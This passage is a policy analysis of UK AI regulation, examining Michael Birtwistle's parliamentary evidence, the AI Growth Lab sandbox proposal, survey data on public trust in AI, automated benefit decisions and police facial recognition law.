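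Birtwistle counted the renaming as part of the government's "deregulatory flavour". That description fits badly because AISI has never been a regulator and narrowing its research repealed no rules. The episode better supports the description "uncritical", at least about bias.

### The AI Growth Lab

Eight days before Birtwistle gave evidence, DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) called for views on a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which approved companies could sell AI products while temporarily exempt from certain rules. This government proposal was closer to deregulation in the ordinary sense.

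One example was radiology, where radiation safety law requires registered professionals to take legal responsibility for each scan and its interpretation. An AI system may flag a possible abnormality, but it cannot report on a scan by itself. In the Growth Lab, a hospital might let a well-tested system report on scans without a doctor checking every result. Supervisors could stop the trial at any time, and a patient harmed by a mistake would keep the usual rights to compensation. If the trial went well, ministers might be able to change the rule for every hospital through secondary legislation, which Parliament examines much less closely than a full Act.

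The government intends to set "red lines" that no trial may cross, including fundamental rights, workers' protections and safety provisions. But the radiology rule exists to protect patients, so it looks like a safety provision. Whether it counts as one will depend largely on how the eventual law defines the term. In March 2026 Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked whether safety obligations would be untouchable. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that the lab would have safeguards built in (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Earl Russell had also asked why a government that took safety seriously was so reluctant to put safety duties in an AI bill.

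So far the lab has not relaxed any rules. An advisory version opened in June 2026 with legal services, and participants must still meet every existing requirement, according to the UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* (2026). The power to suspend rules would come from the Regulating for Growth Bill. John Healey promised in HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (September 2026) that the power would be ready to use next year.

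There is a good case for a sandbox. DSIT cites an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to Britain's annual productivity growth over the next decade. That could mean £55 billion to £140 billion of extra output a year by 2030, some of which would pay for public services. Only 21% of British businesses were using AI. Supervised trials would also show regulators how a product behaves in practice, which they often cannot find out beforehand. Kevin Fong told the October hearing that a sandbox was probably the best compromise, but Birtwistle did not discuss the idea.

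It is less clear that regulation is what holds adoption back. DSIT reports that 60% of businesses responding to an earlier call for evidence described regulation as a barrier, but firms with a complaint are the most likely to respond. The Royal Statistical Society's AI task force welcomed the lab, but argued in *What the AI Growth Lab gets right* that the largest obstacles were missing skills and data not ready for use. If so, suspending rules will produce less growth than ministers hope.

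### Growth, or growth without safeguards?

Nothing in Birtwistle's evidence suggests that he opposes growth or wants less AI. When he warned about public opinion, he assumed that a backlash would be a loss. He also wanted regulators who could tell a hesitant company or police force to go ahead. Clifford made much the same argument in the Action Plan, where he wrote that clear rules give businesses the confidence to invest.

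Clifford and Birtwistle disagree about who should get the benefit of the doubt. Clifford's first principle was to "be on the side of innovators", and he wants ministers to ask whether every measure helps people trying to do something new. Birtwistle's pre-market requirements would put the burden of proof on the innovators. They would probably keep a few products off the market, so his position would reduce growth, at least in the short run.

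"Uncritical" describes the government less well than it did in October 2025. A spokesperson quoted in Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) said that ministers should not assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient", and Andy Burnham has since spoken about the dangers of advanced AI in terms that a reader of the Action Plan would not expect. "Deregulatory" has held up better, since the King's Speech that left out an AI bill included one that would let ministers suspend rules for AI products. The main exception may prove to be the new clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

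## Public trust and the use of AI in public services

Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government should act soon because regulation would help AI spread, whereas ministers have mostly worried that it would slow growth. He described a growing "public trust gap" between how people feel about AI and the government's ambition for its adoption. He argued that people are uneasy about AI and say that regulation would make them more comfortable. They trust aircraft, medicines and food because safety regimes in those industries find the risks and manage them. If AI had similar safeguards, people would have good reason to trust it and would accept more of it.

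Lord Sewell of Sanderstead, a Conservative peer on the committee, was sceptical. He said that anyone who looked up the risks of a drug would never take it, so perhaps it was better to "take some risks". Birtwistle replied that patients can sensibly take a risky drug because a professional has weighed the risks for them, which is only possible if somebody has identified them. He wanted "justified trust", which a publicity campaign that made people like a faulty product would not create.

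His comparison leaves out how long that trust took to build. Kevin Fong, the doctor on the panel, traced today's drug regulation to the thalidomide disaster of the 1950s and early 1960s. Patients now rely on decades of enforcement, and a new AI law would not have that history.

### What people told the pollsters

Birtwistle told the committee that 72% of people said "the number one thing" that would increase their comfort with AI was regulation. The figure comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey run jointly with the Alan Turing Institute. The survey collected responses from 3,513 UK adults between 25 October and 24 November 2024, using a panel that the National Centre for Social Research had recruited at random.

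Respondents saw a list of eight measures and could tick as many as they liked. The most popular, ticked by 72%, was laws and regulations that would prohibit certain uses and "guide the use of all AI technologies". The survey did not ask anyone to rank the measures. More respondents chose procedures for appealing against decisions (65%) than information about how a system had reached a decision about them (61%), although Birtwistle said that information about AI decisions came second.

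Fong seemed to credit the 72% to an Oxford Internet Institute survey of more than 3,700 people, but he had probably merged two polls. Helen Margetts, a professor at the Oxford institute, contributed to a Tony Blair Institute paper that used an Ipsos survey of 3,727 adults. She also worked on a political analysis of the survey that produced the 72%, *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI* (Sippy, Margetts, Modhvadia and colleagues, 2025). That analysis found that 76% of the most left-wing third of respondents chose laws and regulations, as did 70% of the most right-wing third, so Fong was right that support crosses political lines.

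The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Majority of British public support 'laws and regulations'* reports that 62% chose the same answer in the first survey, in 2022/23. Birtwistle called the ten-point rise "incredibly significant in polling terms". Ordinary sampling error can't explain a rise that large, but the first survey left out Northern Ireland and the second deliberately included more people from some groups, though weighting should correct for much of that. The Institute calls such comparisons indicative and "not conclusive evidence of changes over time".

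His other main figure, "88% plus", also comes from the 2024 survey. That share of respondents thought it important for the government or regulators, and not just private companies, to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. Few people would probably disagree with that. In the same survey, 58% said an independent regulator should be responsible for the safe use of AI, and the same share said the companies developing it should also be responsible.

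Neither question covered what people would give up. At the hearing, Birtwistle previewed a poll that did, and said the public put fairness, safety and social benefit ahead of economic gain, speed and international competition. The results came out in early December 2025, a day after the technology secretary effectively dismissed a broad AI bill, as Hersey (2025) noted in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*. Birtwistle's colleague Imogen Parker presented the results in an opinion article, *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025).

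Of the 1,928 UK adults in that poll, 89% agreed that companies should not roll out AI products until they are "proved to be safe, even if this slows things down". Almost three-quarters would restrict or ban some uses on ethical or social grounds even if those uses brought economic benefit. Only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules.

These answers support Birtwistle's summary, but "slows things down" is a vague description of the drawback, and nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe in every use. The poll question closest to Jonathan Reynolds's fear of losing the best foreign models was about favouring British AI companies, even if that meant not using more powerful products from abroad. Parker reports that less than a quarter disagreed, but that figure doesn't show how many agreed and how many had no firm view.

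Support for regulating AI can look weaker when the question is worded differently. In July 2024 ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024) reported that 56% wanted policymakers to move cautiously before creating new laws, to avoid unintended consequences. It also found that 43% preferred moving responsibly at the expense of speed, while 39% preferred moving fast to stay at the frontier. ITIF is an American think tank that usually favours light regulation, and its question mentioned the risks of new laws, whereas the Ada Lovelace Institute's questions focused on the risks of AI. People clearly want safeguards, but the polls are a poor guide to how much they would give up to get them.

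The 72% figure is also awkward for Labour, because respondents endorsed rules for all AI technologies, whereas the promised AI bill would have covered a handful of developers. If the figure supports any bill, it supports something closer to the wider one Birtwistle wants.

### When the state makes the decision

A benefits claimant who distrusts the government's use of AI cannot avoid it the way she could avoid ChatGPT, because she cannot take her claim to a different government. Distrust in public services is therefore more likely to lead to complaints, legal challenges and political backlash than to lost customers.

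Birtwistle complained that some areas, including benefits and tax administration, have no regulator of their own. He added that education regulators have no explicit remit over technology in schools.

In the 2024 survey, only 18% of people had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits such as Universal Credit. Once the survey had described it, 59% were concerned about it, up from 44% two years earlier, and 47% thought it beneficial. More generally, 63% were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives.

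If software wrongly rejects a woman's benefit claim, she must first find out that a computer made the decision, then work out what went wrong and find someone with the power to correct it. Alex Sobel, who now chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, said its proposals aim to ensure that people know when AI is involved in decisions about them and can get redress.

Birtwistle objected that the Data (Use and Access) Act lets organisations make more automated decisions without people's consent. Previously, organisations could generally make a significant decision with no human involvement only if the person explicitly consented, a contract made it necessary or a law authorised it. The Act removes most of that restriction, although organisations must still tell people about such decisions, let them object and provide human review. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health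 records.

Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the Act had "decimated" protections against automated decisions, Computer Weekly reported. That word is too strong, given the safeguards that remain. The change may matter less for benefits than for private services, because government departments could already rely on legislation and seldom needed a claimant's consent.

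Legal safeguards are of little use to people who cannot enforce them. Birtwistle cited a legal analysis that the institute had commissioned from AWO, a data rights agency, about a year and a half before the hearing. By his account, it found that the mechanisms for exercising data and human rights would fail most people in most cases, because redress was hard to get and very expensive, and claims were unlikely to succeed. The analysis suggests that more automated decisions would leave more people with rights they could not use, but it predates the Act, so it cannot show that the Act made redress harder.

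In May 2025 the institute published a blog post with four recommendations for AI in the public sector. Birtwistle did not repeat them to the committee, and they should not be taken as his. According to Burges Salmon's *Strengthening AI Foundations in the Public Sector*, the post called for:

- a "What Works Centre" to collect evidence on which AI tools succeed and where
- a stronger, compulsory version of the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish details of the algorithms they use
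- a taskforce to help local councils buy AI that fits public values and central government standards
- public money for research and dialogue on what people think of AI in public services.

These four measures would help the claimant indirectly. A published record might tell her lawyer that the software exists, and a well-advised public body might not have bought it, but none of them would make her appeal cheaper. The institute was responding to a government in a hurry. DSIT had estimated that automation and simpler services could save up to £36 billion. The institute warned in its post that the public sector did not fully know where AI was already working or failing.

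### Police facial recognition

Birtwistle's best example of unclear law slowing the use of AI is facial recognition, where cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in a case brought by Ed Bridges, whose face the force's cameras had scanned. The court found, among other things, that officers had too much discretion over who to look for and where. Birtwistle told the committee that the judgment set out "the boxes you have to check" to use the technology lawfully. Five years later, forces were still complaining that the law was unclear.

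Sewell objected that the Metropolitan Police had praised the technology's performance at the carnival. Birtwistle said this was the Met's public position and the force was unusually keen. He said many other forces and police and crime commissioners were much more nervous, "certainly in private", because they felt they were having to make judgements about human rights that should be made nationally.

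Private conversations are weak evidence because nobody else can check them. Parker also wrote that many forces had lacked the confidence to use newer biometric technology (which identifies or analyses people from physical traits), but she works for the same institute. The disagreement over what the law permits is easier to confirm. The Met was using live facial recognition while the Equality and Human Rights Commission considered that use incompatible with the rights to privacy, free expression and assembly, according to a 2025 submission to the committee's inquiry by the research project PROBabLE Futures. A chief constable who saw this disagreement had good reason to hesitate.

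Unclear law worries cautious police forces but lets bolder ones write their own policies. In 2022 a House of Lords committee complained that all 43 forces were free to commission "whatever tools they like", as Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI* reported. A clear law might therefore increase the use of AI in some places and reduce it in others.

The example also fits Birtwistle's argument about trust less well than it first appears. In the 2024 survey, 91% of people thought police facial recognition was beneficial, the highest figure for any of the eight uses, and 39% were concerned about it. The forces wanted legal cover, and public reluctance was evidently not what held them back. Regulation can provide that cover even if public opinion of AI stays the same.

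Concern was higher among the people most likely to suffer from errors, at 57% for Black respondents and 52% for Asian respondents. For them the content of a law would matter more than its clarity, since a clear law could still permit a biased system.

By December 2025 the government was consulting on a legal framework for police use of biometrics. On 18 December the Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote to ask for clear limits on adding children to watchlists and a response to new evidence of racial bias in the algorithm police used, according to MLex's *UK told to tighten facial recognition rules after committee calls for safeguards* (2025). The Ada Lovelace Institute had published proposals for biometrics law that May in *An eye on the future*, which Birtwistle's institute profile lists among his featured work. In September 2026 the committee still listed scanning faces in public without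 consent among its concerns about AI, and called the law on AI as a whole "patchy and confused".

### Would a law make people trust AI?

People who say that regulation would make them more comfortable are predicting their feelings about a law they have not seen, and their behaviour may not match that prediction. By November 2024, with no AI law in place, 40% of UK adults had used a large language model for at least one of the tasks in the survey. In Margetts and Mökander's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust* (2025), Margetts says that people are taking up AI tools faster than any earlier digital technology.

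The survey also could not have shown that something other than safeguards would work better, because all eight measures on its list were safeguards of some kind. It did not offer options such as "more practice" or "fewer mistakes".

Using AI may affect how much people trust it. In the Tony Blair Institute's poll, which Ipsos carried out between 30 May and 4 June 2025, 56% of people who had never used AI saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of weekly users. But people who already like AI are more likely to use it every week, and regular users tend to be younger, male and better paid, so use may not explain the whole gap. In the same poll, 38% named a lack of trust in AI's outputs as the main barrier to using it, more than named any other barrier. A law can require testing, but people who have caught a chatbot making things up may not trust chatbots until they become more accurate.

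Sewell thought fear would fade by itself. One day, he suggested, self-driving cars "will just be there and we will think nothing of them". He may yet be right, but concern rose between the 2022/23 and 2024 surveys for all six uses of AI that both covered, while language models were becoming familiar. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* reports that even people with good personal experiences of AI worry about its effect on society.

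Self-driving cars are also a difficult case for Birtwistle's argument. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act, his model of a framework law, in May 2024. That autumn, 75% of people surveyed were concerned about driverless cars, the highest share for any of the eight uses. This is hardly a fair test of regulation, because few respondents are likely to have known much about the Act and no driverless cars were yet on the roads under it. But the result does suggest that passing a law does little for public confidence until people can see the law working.

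Fong put more weight on education and on involving people in design. He told the committee that there would be no trust in technologies "dropped on us from 36,000 feet by the Silicon Valley bros". Peach, who directs the Centre for Collective Intelligence Design at the charity Nesta, describes a similar approach there, in which more than 100 representative members of the public judge whether particular public-sector tools are acceptable. They have assessed one that helps social workers take notes.

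Some participants in Sarah Kiden's research at Southampton asked why they should join design exercises when big technology companies would decide what to release anyway. Involving the public probably builds more trust when somebody has the power to act on what people say, and regulation is one way to provide that power.

The Tony Blair Institute wants a national programme of training and outreach, along with robust safety testing and proportionate regulation, so that public trust in AI is deserved. It does not treat education as a substitute for rules. Birtwistle's position is similar, though he and the Institute differ over the scope of a first AI bill.

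People must also trust whoever enforces the rules. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of survey research, found general support for regulation but low to moderate trust in governments to do it well. In the institute's late 2025 poll, 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's. If that concern is common, a law that left decisions to ministers might reassure few people, which strengthens the case for an independent regulator.

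The argument that regulation aids adoption looks stronger for organisations than for individuals. Parker cites a study by the Royal College of General Practitioners and the Nuffield Trust, in which a large majority of GPs saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to using AI. She also quotes Narayan accepting that ethical concerns were a major barrier for many business leaders. Like police chiefs, doctors and managers may have to answer for a system's mistakes, so they have a practical reason to want rules. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee adopted the broader claim, warning that AI will not spread through the economy if people do not trust it.

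A new framework for police facial recognition would be a better test of how much a law could change this than another opinion poll. Researchers could see whether the hesitant forces began to use the technology, whether the Met used it less, and whether Black and Asian Londoners became less worried about it.
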